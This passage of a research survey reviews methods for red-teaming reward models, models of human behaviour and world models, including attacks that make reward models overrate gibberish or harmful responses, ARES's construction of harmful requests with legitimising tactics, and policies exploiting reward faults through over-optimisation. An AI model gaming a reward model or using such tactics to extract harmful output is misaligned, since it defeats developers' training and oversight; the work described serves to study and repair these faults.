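| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | A long answer with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | An answer without punctuation |

According to human judges, replacing words with synonyms succeeded in 13–20% of cases, and training a policy on the target model for too long succeeded in 18–24%. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, so a reviewer can't rely on a stock list of bad texts and has to find new ones for each model.

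The middle row also shows how much the choice of judge matters. With Llama 405B as the only judge, the 70B model would have looked fairly robust, although people rejected most of the responses it had rated highly. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may deceive language-model judges too. Adv-RM has a similar gap, since it can't find a response that both of its reward models overrate.

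### Searching with the model's own scores

Adv-RM looks for bad responses with high scores, but a good response with a low score is also a failure. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches for both without a list of features that might influence the score. It does this by steering a language model as it generates responses.

To find good responses with low scores, the researchers start with a policy that already follows the preferences in the data. At each step, the policy proposes its five most probable next tokens (word fragments). The reward model scores the response so far with each candidate added, and the program favours the lowest score, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. Since every token comes from a policy that follows the preferences, the finished response should still be acceptable. To find bad responses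 with high scores, they train a policy on the same data with the preferences reversed and favour the highest score. A response counts as a failure if its score reverses people's ranking, for instance if the new version of a preferred response scores below the response that people had rejected.

They tested this method on 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on two safety datasets. The method was better at finding failures among preferred responses than random changes or prompts that named suspicious features, and about as good at finding them among rejected responses. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens uncovered more failures among rejected responses but made the text less readable.

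Pathmanathan and Huang assume that steered responses are still good, and they checked this with two language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, not with people. They point out that the examples could go to human annotators for another round of labelling. This would be especially useful for responses that read badly, because some people might agree with a low score for a polite refusal full of misspellings.

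### Gibberish with a high score

Zhang and colleagues extend the search to meaningless text. An attacking language model writes a response, and a fixed rule replaces each of its tokens with another. In one version, the rule is a random shuffle of the vocabulary. The reward model scores the resulting text, and reinforcement learning trains the attacking model to raise that score. The attack needs access only to the reward model's scores, not its weights.

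The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. The researchers trained the attack on 10,000 real user prompts and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average. The shuffled text averaged −18.2 before training and 43.8 afterwards. After training, all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the reward model does not give high scores to nonsense in general. The text produced after training contained particular patterns, including repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. Two versions of the attack succeeded 93% and 98% of the time against a second target, built on a different language model.

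No person labelled these responses, so the comparison assumes that GPT-5's answers are better than meaningless text, which is hard to dispute. Length also affected the scores. In a version that decoded one model's tokens with another model's vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens averaged only about 7 points, while the full 2,048 scored above 30. A reviewer who tried only short texts would have missed the high scores.

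Chatbots are unlikely to produce gibberish in ordinary use, because they start from models that write fluently and a penalty on drift keeps them close to that starting point. Zhang and colleagues switched the penalty off, and no ordinary training run shuffles the vocabulary. But only the reward tests whether a policy's output makes sense during training, so if the penalty is weak enough, optimisation can reach any text that scores well, including gibberish.

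A rough calculation shows when gibberish would earn more reward than an ordinary answer despite the KL penalty. The gibberish scores 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. For a policy that always gives the same response, KL is the negative logarithm of the probability that the starting model assigns to that response. If β, the weight on the penalty, is 0.01 and an ordinary answer scores like GPT-5's with no KL penalty, gibberish earns more when its KL is below 2,630, or 1.28 per token over 2,048 tokens. The starting model would have to give the tokens a typical probability of at least 28%, or 88% if β is 0.1. Random text falls far short of either threshold, but highly repetitive text might not, because a language model soon predicts the next repetition with near certainty. Training would still have to find such a text.

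The results of Bukharin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their attacking model, which had no shuffled vocabulary, still inserted random text into its answers, although it was rewarded for disagreement between two models as well as for a high score. Policies that they merely trained for too long mostly wrote sensible answers with quirks such as excessive formatting. Ordinary over-optimisation is therefore more likely to produce readable faults than gibberish. The objection is also weaker where a reward model ranks or filters texts from outsiders, who could submit gibberish directly.

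### Testing the reward model and the policy together

A fault in the reward model is most dangerous when the policy already behaves badly in the same cases. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for this combination in a chatbot's handling of harmful requests. A language model composes each request from four parts: a topic, a persona for the asker, a goal and a tactic that makes the request look legitimate. It also writes one harmful and one safe response to the request. The policy answers the request, and another language model rates the answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5. The reward model separately scores the two prepared responses.

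Failures fall into three types. In type A, the reward model gives a high score to harmful content that the policy would not produce. In type B, the policy gives a harmful answer, but the reward model scores it low, so further training should correct it. In type C, both models fail, and further training would reinforce the harm. The program combines parts at random for 500 rounds, then raises the weight of any part that has contributed to a success, and of related parts. It stops at 4,000 failures. In this experiment, 63.5% of attempts succeeded.

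The repair first trains the reward model on types A and C, then trains the policy on the prompts behind types B and C, using scores from the repaired reward model. Liang and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The "before" figures for the policy come from a version trained only to be helpful.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers by the policy, HarmBench | 75% | 95% |
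| Safe answers by the policy, StrongReject | 79% | 97% |
| Harmless requests that the policy wrongly refuses | 7% | 10% |
| Reward model's accuracy on a hard set of harmful requests | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Reward model's accuracy where it should favour answering | 95.2% | 93.4% |
| Attack attempts that succeed | 63.5% | 4.3% |

Repairing the reward model seems to have helped. The policy scored 86% on HarmBench when the researchers trained only the policy, using the original reward model and 3,000 attack prompts. It scored 91% after the full procedure, which used only 2,000 prompts.

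A language model labelled all the failures. Three security researchers checked 100 responses and agreed with every "safe" label and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. This supports the labels for plain cases of harm in a single exchange, the only cases the method covers. The fall to 4.3% is weaker evidence than the two benchmarks because it measures the success of the same kind of attack that supplied the training data. Liang and colleagues say that ARES does not defend against some specialised attacks, such as strings of characters added to a prompt to stop the model from refusing.

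### What repair achieves

Higher scores against known attacks do not prove that policies trained on a reward model will be better. Bukharin and colleagues tested such policies directly. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as preferred and an attack response as rejected, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the retrained reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a standard one.

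In their gold-model experiment, however, the best policy performance was only slightly higher. A developer who knew when to stop training would gain little. Developers who do not know when to stop, as is usual when nobody can measure true quality during training, would get a wider margin for error.

The method took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attack examples made the later policy worse, perhaps because the examples are so similar. People don't label these pairs, so the method depends on the attack nearly always producing poor answers. For the largest target, people confirmed only 79% of the answers as poor, so about a fifth of those pairs could teach the wrong preference or none.

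The training runs on real preference data also have a weakness, because only models judged the resulting policies, not people. The researchers repaired only 8-billion-parameter models, and used DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70B reward model as judges. Llama 405B had missed most of the failures that people saw in the 70B model, and the 70B model had itself given gibberish high scores.

Tamber and colleagues found a smaller benefit with a different repair. They trained reward models against several kinds of adversarial edit at once, and penalised them whenever an edited text scored higher than the original. In one test, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the policy trained with the repaired reward model won 46% of the time and the policy trained with the standard one won 43%. The rest were ties. The difference was statistically significant, and the first policy had also drifted less from its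 starting point.

Their experiments also show that training a model against one attack may not protect it from another. Training against token swaps chosen using the model's gradients cut that attack's success rate from 95% to 68%, but an attack that replaces words with others that fit the context still succeeded 97% of the time. After the combined training, the word-replacement attack also succeeded 97% of the time, although it needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Running one team's attack on another team's repaired model would be a more demanding test. Zhang and colleagues did not test any repair, and they name training on their gibberish as future work.

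Most of these repairs only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary responses. Pathmanathan and Huang's repaired models ranked 62.7% and 67.0% of test pairs correctly, against 63.3% and 68.8% before, or about three and nine fewer pairs out of 512. But accuracy held up only when they retrained the model from scratch. On one dataset, fine-tuning the existing model on the failures alone lowered its accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Liang and colleagues had to mix in examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Without these, the policy refused 19% of harmless requests instead of 10%.

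Some faults may take less work to fix. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the last layer of a reward model to reduce its dependence on chosen attributes. Policies trained with the edited models were less wordy and less sycophantic. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025. The method covers only attributes that its designers list in advance, so it complements an open search for failures.

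### Faults in the comparisons

The comparisons themselves may be a poor record of what people want, and an attack that treats them as correct can't reveal this. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to inspect the data before training. The method groups the data by topic and measures whether the labels in each group favour or penalise a given feature of the responses. It repeats the calculation on two separate halves of the data, keeps the effects that point the same way in both, and ranks them by size. A reviewer could then see, for example, whether annotators rewarded a warm tone only in conversations about grief or also in answers about tax. A purely random effect would point the same way in both halves 50% of the time, so a reviewer should also read the comparisons behind the largest effects.

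The annotators who compare answers are not always consistent either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical annotator often treated similar prompts differently. The damage depends on the kind of inconsistency. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but a third of their choices are random. They then choose A five times in six, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of 1.6 points. The lead is smaller than it should be, but the order is right. If tired annotators choose whichever answer sounds more confident, the order can be wrong.

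One of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples shows why a reviewer should read the data as well as attack the model. Both responses in the original pair help with a serious crime, and the reward model scores them 3.3 and 2.1. A refusal produced by the search scores −1.2. Annotators had no refusal to choose in the original pair, so the low score may reflect a gap in the data. But the refusal is also full of misspellings and stray capitals, which the model may have penalised. Correcting these errors and rescoring the refusal would help separate the two explanations.

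## Experiments that test models of human behaviour

Testing a model of human behaviour requires people, or convincing stand-ins for them, whereas a reviewer can test a reward model with almost any text, even gibberish. The simplest experiment compares the behaviour model's predictions with what people outside its training data actually do. More demanding experiments pair the AI system that uses the model with an unusual partner, search for plausible human behaviour that makes the system fail, or replace the model with an alternative and measure how much the system's policy changes. Accurate predictions are the weakest evidence of the four, because a model can describe most people well and still give the system wrong predictions about the rest.

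### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers often test AI agents with a user simulator, a program that stands in for human users and is now usually a language model. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an air purifier. The agent looks up and changes orders under the company's rules, and a program checks whether the final database matches the expected result.

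*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models in the role of a customer. The people and the models dealt with the same agent (GPT-5.2) on the same 165 tasks. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, which also showed how much people differ from one another.

The comparison produces a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

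USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover the customer's style, the way the customer gives out information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each averages several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Polite expressions such as "please" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 7. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, across five levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

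People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and four models fine-tuned to imitate users or to behave more like people scored between 47 and 67. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

The simulators were too cooperative. In one task, a person answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode, gave other details only when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking in another task, the person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

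The agent succeeded less often with the four fine-tuned models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, since these models resembled people even less than the others did. A simulator could therefore match the human success rate by making mistakes that customers don't make, so a reviewer should compare the conversations as well as the outcomes.

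The size of the inflation is uncertain. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, so some may have accepted a solution other than the one in the script. That would make the agent look worse with people than it was. A language model also removed conversations in which people played their role badly. This makes the agent look better than it would with a company's real customers, some of whom are confused or careless.

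Simulators that also grade the agent add a second bias. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's resemblance to a human and by 18% for its overall performance.

Better instructions may not solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial was small and tested only one prompt, but it shows that correcting some features can make others worse.

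A simulator with a high index could also miss rare behaviour that matters to a red team, because the behavioural scores compare averages. If one customer in a hundred is furious and the rest are calm, a simulator that makes every customer very slightly irritable could match the average without ever producing a furious one.

### What counts as validation

How closely a simulator must match people depends on what a reviewer wants to conclude from it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to justify using language models as participants. In the heuristic approach, researchers show that simulated and human answers agree in one setting and assume they will agree in a related one. In statistical calibration, researchers collect some human answers in the setting of interest and use them to correct the simulated ones.

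Heuristic evidence can make a model look more accurate than it is, because a model that finds an effect in almost every test will reproduce most of the real ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison covering 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

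In its simplest form, calibration uses this formula:

corrected average = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

An estimate from a large number of simulated cases can be corrected using a smaller set that has both simulated and human answers. Suppose an agent succeeds with 80% of 10,000 simulated customers. On 200 of the same tasks, it succeeds with 80% of simulated customers and 64% of people. Subtracting this 16-point difference from the 80% measured on all 10,000 gives a corrected estimate of 64%. The correction removes the simulator's average bias, provided that the 200 tasks and the people are representative.

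With these success rates, the simple formula gives a more precise estimate than the 200 human results alone only if simulated and human outcomes on the same task have a correlation above about 0.42. Below that, adding the simulated cases makes the estimate less precise. More refined versions of the formula give simulated outcomes less weight when they correlate weakly with human outcomes.

Calibration is suited to estimating an average, such as an agent's success rate. A red team looking for rare failures can use an uncalibrated simulator to suggest candidates, then check them with people. Hullman and colleagues consider simulation useful for such exploration, as long as nobody treats the simulated results as confirmation. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain.

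Centaur raises the question of validation on a larger scale. Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) fine-tuned a language model on data from psychology experiments and claimed that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They measured how much probability it gave to choices made by people left out of its training data, and to choices in experiments left out entirely. They also ran it through experiments with its own earlier choices fed back as input, and tested whether its internal states helped predict brain scans.

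Having a model act on its own is a harder test than having it predict a person's next action. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the model that best predicted Minecraft players' next actions had built only 71% of a house after 20 minutes of playing alone, compared with 95% for people. Its small errors seem to accumulate when it plays alone, because it is continuing from its own earlier actions rather than a person's.

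Hullman and colleagues class the tests of Centaur as heuristic because agreement with human results in any number of experiments cannot rule out systematic errors in one not yet run with people. Centaur's creators can reply that they tested it on whole experiments it had not seen, which is stronger evidence than testing it on new people in familiar experiments. But this supports the claim that Centaur can predict behaviour in any experiment only as far as the held-out experiments resemble the new one. Living for months with a household robot that alters one's routine, for example, would be very different from most psychology experiments.

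Simulated participants can lead to a different practical conclusion than human participants. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested two methods of learning a user's writing style. A program summarised short articles, the user edited each summary for an audience such as children, and the program tried to learn from the edits. One method gave the program the five most recent edits as examples, and the other kept a written list of the user's apparent preferences. When GPT-4o acted as the user, after a single summary both methods beat a program that learned nothing, and then they levelled off. When 30 people did the task, only the list method improved significantly between the first summary and the last.

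The human result is weak too. Only eight people used the list method, and all of them seemed to delete sentences and rewrite little, which Gröner and Chiou treat as a possible sign of fatigue. They had already excluded 18 people who finished in under five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. Those exclusions make sense in a study of writing preferences, but tired and hasty people would be among the most useful participants in a red-team exercise, because a writing assistant will have users like them.

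### Changing the person

Simulated participants do not tire, which some researchers consider an advantage. But a system trained or tested only with them may never encounter someone who stops halfway through a task. A reviewer can deliberately add this behaviour to a test.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play a version of the cooking game Overcooked with models of human players. In the game, two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers checked the agents with unit tests, an idea borrowed from software engineering. Each test sets up one specific situation and checks whether the agent responds correctly.

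The researchers turned to unit tests because average scores hide rare failures. When they tried testing with human partners, people's play varied so much that the tests would have needed huge samples.

The researchers wrote the tests by listing unusual situations and reducing each to a few concrete starting positions in which the right move would be obvious to a person. They then watched the trained agents, played in ways that went against the agents' habits, and added tests for the weaknesses they found. Five of the ten types of test change the state of the kitchen, for example by leaving a finished soup on a counter, and the other five depend on the partner.

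| The partner's behaviour | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Insists on delivering a soup while the agent is in the way | Step aside |
| Blocks the dispenser the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Holds the same object as the agent and is closer to using it | Put the object down |

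No trained agent scored above 65%. To check that the tests were fair, Knott and colleagues gave them to a hand-written planning program. It scored 86% on the kitchen tests, 95% on the partner tests that require no memory, and 75% on the two that require memory, in which the partner stands still or acts at random.

The unit tests and the average score often disagreed about which training method was better. Starting training games from positions in recorded human games improved the unit-test results but left the average score unchanged or lowered it. Training with a mixture of imitation models and hand-designed human models raised the average score but left the unit-test results about the same. Knott and colleagues suggest that the average rose because the partners used to calculate it were a similar mixture. Testing a system with the same kind of simulator that trained it may therefore measure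 how familiar the system is with that kind of simulator.

The tests do not cover some important changes in a partner's performance. The researchers considered novices and experts as partners, but the final list has no test for either, and it includes no partner who improves during the game. A reviewer could add a partner whose error rate falls from 30% to 5% over 20 games. An agent that rightly took over the beginner's work should hand it back as the partner improves. A test for fatigue would need a partner who slows down and makes more mistakes as the session goes on.

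Knott and colleagues also dropped situations with no clear right response. This makes a test easy to score, but it removes many of the cases where the person's wishes matter most. If the partner's hands are empty, for instance, the agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on how the partner likes to play. The researchers suggest accepting any of several reasonable responses, but this would still not show whether the agent had noticed the partner's preference.

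Hostile partners raise a different difficulty. A partner free to do anything can stand at the delivery counter and hold every agent's score at zero, which reveals nothing about the agent under test. Restricting the partner's actions avoids this, but Knott and colleagues warn that a restricted adversary may not resemble real people. A reviewer could instead score a hostile partner H by

regret(H) = best score any agent could achieve with H − score of the tested agent with H

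If the partner never leaves the delivery counter, the best possible score and the tested agent's score are both 0, so the regret is 0 − 0 = 0. If the partner blocks the counter for a while and then moves, a good agent might score 60 points. If the tested agent gives up and scores 20, the regret is 40, and the reviewer has found a fault in the agent. Estimating the best possible score takes extra work, usually training another agent with the same partner. Regret shows only that the agent could have done better, so someone still has to judge whether a real person might behave like H.

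### Searching for plausible behaviour

Unit tests cover only the situations a reviewer has thought of. An automatic search can find others, and the main difficulty is keeping the simulated people believable.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for failures in the shared control of a robot arm. A person steers the arm with a joystick towards one of two bottles, while the robot infers which bottle the person wants and helps to reach it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis mainly tested hindsight optimisation, a widely used algorithm that models people as steering approximately optimally towards their goal.

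A search for the single worst case would find someone who always pushes the joystick the wrong way. That case is easy to find and unlikely in practice, and designers would learn little from it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the worst failure at every level of chosen measures. In one search, the measures were how far the person strayed from the best path and how far apart the bottles stood.

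A scenario has two parts. θ contains five sideways deviations in the person's intended path, and φ contains the positions of the bottles. The search works as follows:

1. Divide the possible values of the two measures into a grid of empty cells.
2. For a fixed number of initial rounds, choose θ and φ at random. After that, pick a stored scenario at random and make small random changes to its θ and φ.
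3. Simulate the person and the robot until the arm reaches the right bottle or ten seconds pass.
4. Record the time taken, f, and calculate the two measures to find the scenario's cell.
5. Store the scenario if the cell is empty or if f is higher than for the scenario already there.
6. Return to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is complete.

The resulting map of failures shows how imprecise a person's steering can be before the robot fails, and how this depends on the distance between the bottles. Random sampling covers much less of the map, partly because randomly placed bottles are usually a medium distance apart. MAP-Elites also found a wider range of failures than an optimiser built to find a single worst case.

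Some of the failures were predictable, such as a robot that approached the wrong bottle because the person steered very erratically. Surprisingly, the arm also never reached the right bottle when the two bottles stood in a column in front of the robot, even though the person steered almost perfectly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the failures to details of the algorithm's implementation and reproduced some of the failures on a real robot with a person at the joystick.

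The simulated behaviour stayed plausible mainly because of the program that generated it. In pilot studies, people pushed the joystick hard to correct the robot and eased off when it took over. The simulated person behaves similarly, giving commands proportional to the distance from the next point on the intended path. The search can move each of the five points sideways by at most 5 centimetres and must keep the bottles within the arm's reach. Because the map records how far the person strayed, a reviewer can also set aside failures that require very poor steering.

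A combination of errors can be very unlikely even when each error is within its limit. Suppose a person's five deviations are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. All five would exceed 4 centimetres in either direction only about once in five million attempts, yet the search may use that combination freely. The combination could be common for someone whose badly adjusted joystick makes all their errors go the same way. A reviewer therefore needs data on how one person's errors are correlated as well as on their usual size.

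The same kind of search could test a model that predicts where pedestrians will walk. Each scenario would consist of a pedestrian's recent path and what the pedestrian does next, and the score would be the forecast error or, better, how close the car comes to hitting someone. Small changes to the recent path can matter a lot. If a simple predictor assumes that the pedestrian will keep the average velocity of the last second, moving the latest observed position 10 centimetres sideways moves the forecast for four seconds ahead by 50 centimetres, which could change whether the pedestrian is predicted to be on the pavement or in the road. To keep the path plausible, the search would have to limit walking speed, acceleration and turning, and compare whole paths with recordings of real pedestrians.

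Another way to search is to list a system's assumptions and challenge them one at a time. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) had a simple chatbot question a team of ChatGPT and one of the researchers. The team kept a list of the possible states of a robot's surroundings and the actions the robot could take. Each round began with a list of possible sequences of state, action and next state. The chatbot then identified what was assumed to be true before each action and what the action was supposed to achieve, and asked broader questions, such as whether independent sources described ways the task could fail. The team revised its list of states and actions after each step.

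After five rounds in each of eight settings, a standard planning program found safe plans for 350 of 400 test tasks (87.5%), including 44 of 50 household cleaning tasks. The program relied on Sheetz and colleagues' own description of the world, so the result shows only that safe plans existed within that description, not that they would work in practice. Ten of 12 trials with real robots ended safely, and the team attributes the other two outcomes to the robot's failure to recognise hazards by colour.

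The exercise tested the team's understanding of the surroundings. It did not directly test a model of human behaviour, but the robots' safety measures still contained one. In one trial, a robot asked for help after an object fell out of reach. In another, a robot asked for supervision because it might hit a table. These responses are safe only if someone notices the request and answers it correctly. A reviewer could add that assumption to the list and repeat the trials with a person who is asleep, distracted or too quick to say yes.

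### Replacing the human model

A search can find a failure without revealing how much the human-behaviour model contributed to it. To measure that, a reviewer can give the system a rival model, leave everything else unchanged, and let it compute or learn a new policy. Comparing the old and new policies in the same situations gives two useful quantities. The first is the share of situations in which the system chooses a different action. The second is what the original choice of model costs if people really behave like the rival, H₂:

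cost = J(H₂, policy for H₂) − J(H₂, policy for H₁)

Here J is the expected total reward when a given kind of person and a given policy work together. The amount a robot's actions change can differ widely from the amount J changes. For example, a robot can walk round the other side of a table without lowering J. If it stops asking before it acts, J may fall sharply even though only one action in a thousand has changed.

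Laidlaw and colleagues did something close to this in Minecraft. They trained an assistant with each of eight human models, then tested every assistant with all eight simulated players. They measured how much of the house each pair finished and how many blocks the player had to place or break, but not how often the assistants chose different actions.

The table compares four of the human models. The second column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the actions of real people playing alone. The last column gives the median number of actions that the eight simulated players still had to take with an assistant, compared with a median of 241 without one.

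| Human model used in training | Probability of people's real actions | House built alone in 20 minutes | Player's actions with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, without search | 0.0005% | 100% | 227 |
| Reward-maximising, with search | 0.1% | 100% | 212 |
| Imitation of recorded players | 15% | 71% | 201 |
| Imitation combined with search | 14% | 91% | 182 |

The last two models predicted people about equally well, but the assistant trained with the second saved its players 59 actions instead of 40. Choosing by prediction alone would have slightly favoured the less useful model. The comparison also shows why a good rival model should fit the existing data about as well as the original. When both fit well, a change in policy reveals a decision that the data have not settled. A change produced by a poorly fitting rival shows only that the data matter.

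The same experiment gives an idea of how much harm a wrong model can do. A simulated player of the last type in the table needed 250 actions alone and 183 with the assistant trained for that type. With the assistant trained for the first type, the player needed 230, so the wrong model lost 47 of the 67 actions that a suitable assistant saved. The opposite mismatch was worse than having no assistant, as a player of the first type needed 389 actions alone and 450 with the assistant trained for the last type.

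Laidlaw and colleagues then tested their chosen assistant, trained with the last model in the table, on 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four, in varying order, were alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. The participants did not know which assistant they had. They rated the chosen assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the chosen assistant than alone, and were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player removed one or two wrong ones.

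This is good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people, at least in a game with a fixed and visible goal. The human model was also built from only 18 recorded games by five people. But the participants did not play with assistants trained on the rival human models, so the study does not show whether the large differences seen in simulation would also appear with real people. Repeating the study with two assistants that differed only in their human model would answer that question.

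The test is easier to run on systems that keep their human-behaviour model separate, as Heitzig and Potham's robot does. With a chatbot, a reviewer can only vary the clues about the user, such as spelling, stated age or apparent expertise, while keeping the request the same. If the advice changes, the chatbot has responded to the clue, but the reviewer still has to work out whether it drew a false conclusion about the user or adjusted reasonably.

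## Experiments that test world models

A world model predicts events, such as whether a cup falls or a door opens, so a reviewer can check its predictions without asking anyone what they prefer. The share of events that the model predicts correctly in replayed recordings is a poor guide to safety, because a planner tends to choose plans that its model overrates.

A world model that wrongly predicts that reaching across the stove is safe, but makes no other mistakes, may be right about 99.8% of recorded arm movements. But if that reach is the quickest way to the kettle, a planner using the model will choose it whenever it needs the kettle.

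### Accurate prediction and good control

Researchers call this problem objective mismatch, because developers train the model to predict well but the system uses it to choose actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lambert and colleagues (2020), who found that a model that assigns higher probability to the next recorded state does not necessarily lead to better control.

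Lambert and colleagues also deliberately built a bad world model for Cartpole, a task in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A search program altered the model's last layer to make control worse, with a penalty if the model became less accurate on held-out recordings. Control became much worse, but the measured accuracy did not fall. The experiment shows that a good accuracy score cannot rule out such a model. It does not show that ordinary training would produce one, because the program could change the model's weights directly.

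Long forecasts add to the problem because the model predicts each step from its own earlier predictions. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, a 20-step forecast is entirely correct 82% of the time and a 100-step forecast 37% of the time.

Some systems lower a plan's score when the model's prediction of its outcome is uncertain. This helps only if the uncertainty estimates are high where the predictions are likely to be wrong, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which unreliable estimates impaired performance. They add that a model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on the plans the system selects. A reviewer should therefore take the plans the robot chose with, say, a 95% predicted chance of success and count how many succeeded.

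### Where a fault starts

Wang and colleagues divide a system built around a world model into six stages. A fault at any stage could cause the household robot to spill the tea.

| Stage | An invented fault |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The recordings contain no thick rugs |
| State and memory | The robot remembers a chair where it stood yesterday |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts that a full cup will stay upright in a fast turn |
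| Evaluation and planning | The forecast includes the spill, but the planner counts only collisions |
| Action and control | The wheels brake half a second late |
| Feedback and update | A safety filter slows a turn, but the log records the fast turn as safe |

Reviewers assign a failure to the earliest stage at which a safety-relevant error occurred. If a robot causes a spill because a rug was missing from the recordings, its bad forecast and bad plan are consequences of that gap. Reviewers can't determine this from the spill alone. They need a record of what the robot observed, where it estimated objects to be, what it predicted for each alternative, what it chose and what its motors did.

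In a structured but not exhaustive survey of 163 works available by September 2026, many works establish a fault in the world model or its plans, but fewer trace the fault to an action and its effects. None of the evaluation resources compared in the survey measures all of the following under one definition of a hazard: the model's internal state, its ranking of alternatives, physical harm, the speed of intervention and the effect of repeated updates. Most datasets also contain only what happened, although a world model is useful because it predicts what would have happened otherwise.

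There is even less evidence about people. For settings that robots share with people, the survey relies on general background and studies of cooperating robots. Wang and colleagues warn that extending those results requires explicit assumptions about human behaviour. The simulated people in a world model therefore need their own tests.

### Searching for the largest gap

The most direct method compares what the model predicts for a plan with what the plan does. Wang and colleagues recommend a version of it, though they found no established procedure in the studies they examined. They propose a fixed set of plans, which a reviewer can turn into a search:

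1. Choose a starting situation and a set of plans, including the planner's favourites and some that it narrowly rejects.
2. Record the model's prediction for every plan before running any of them.
3. Run each plan from the same starting situation in an independent simulator or at a controlled test site.
4. Subtract the actual value of each plan from its predicted value. Keep the plans with the largest positive gaps, change them slightly and return to step 2.

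Wang and colleagues also calculate regret, because the size of the gap does not determine how much it matters. Regret here is the actual value of the best available plan minus the actual value of the plan the model selects.

Suppose the robot has four ways of bringing the tea, valued from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Predicted value | Actual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the hall | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
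| Cross the rug | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.50 |
| Go through the garden | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| Wait until the resident sits down | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 |

The gaps average zero. The robot crosses the rug, and the regret is 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38. The forecasts for the rug and the garden are equally wrong, but if only the garden forecast were corrected, the robot would still cross the rug. Correcting the rug forecast would send the robot through the hall and reduce the regret to zero.

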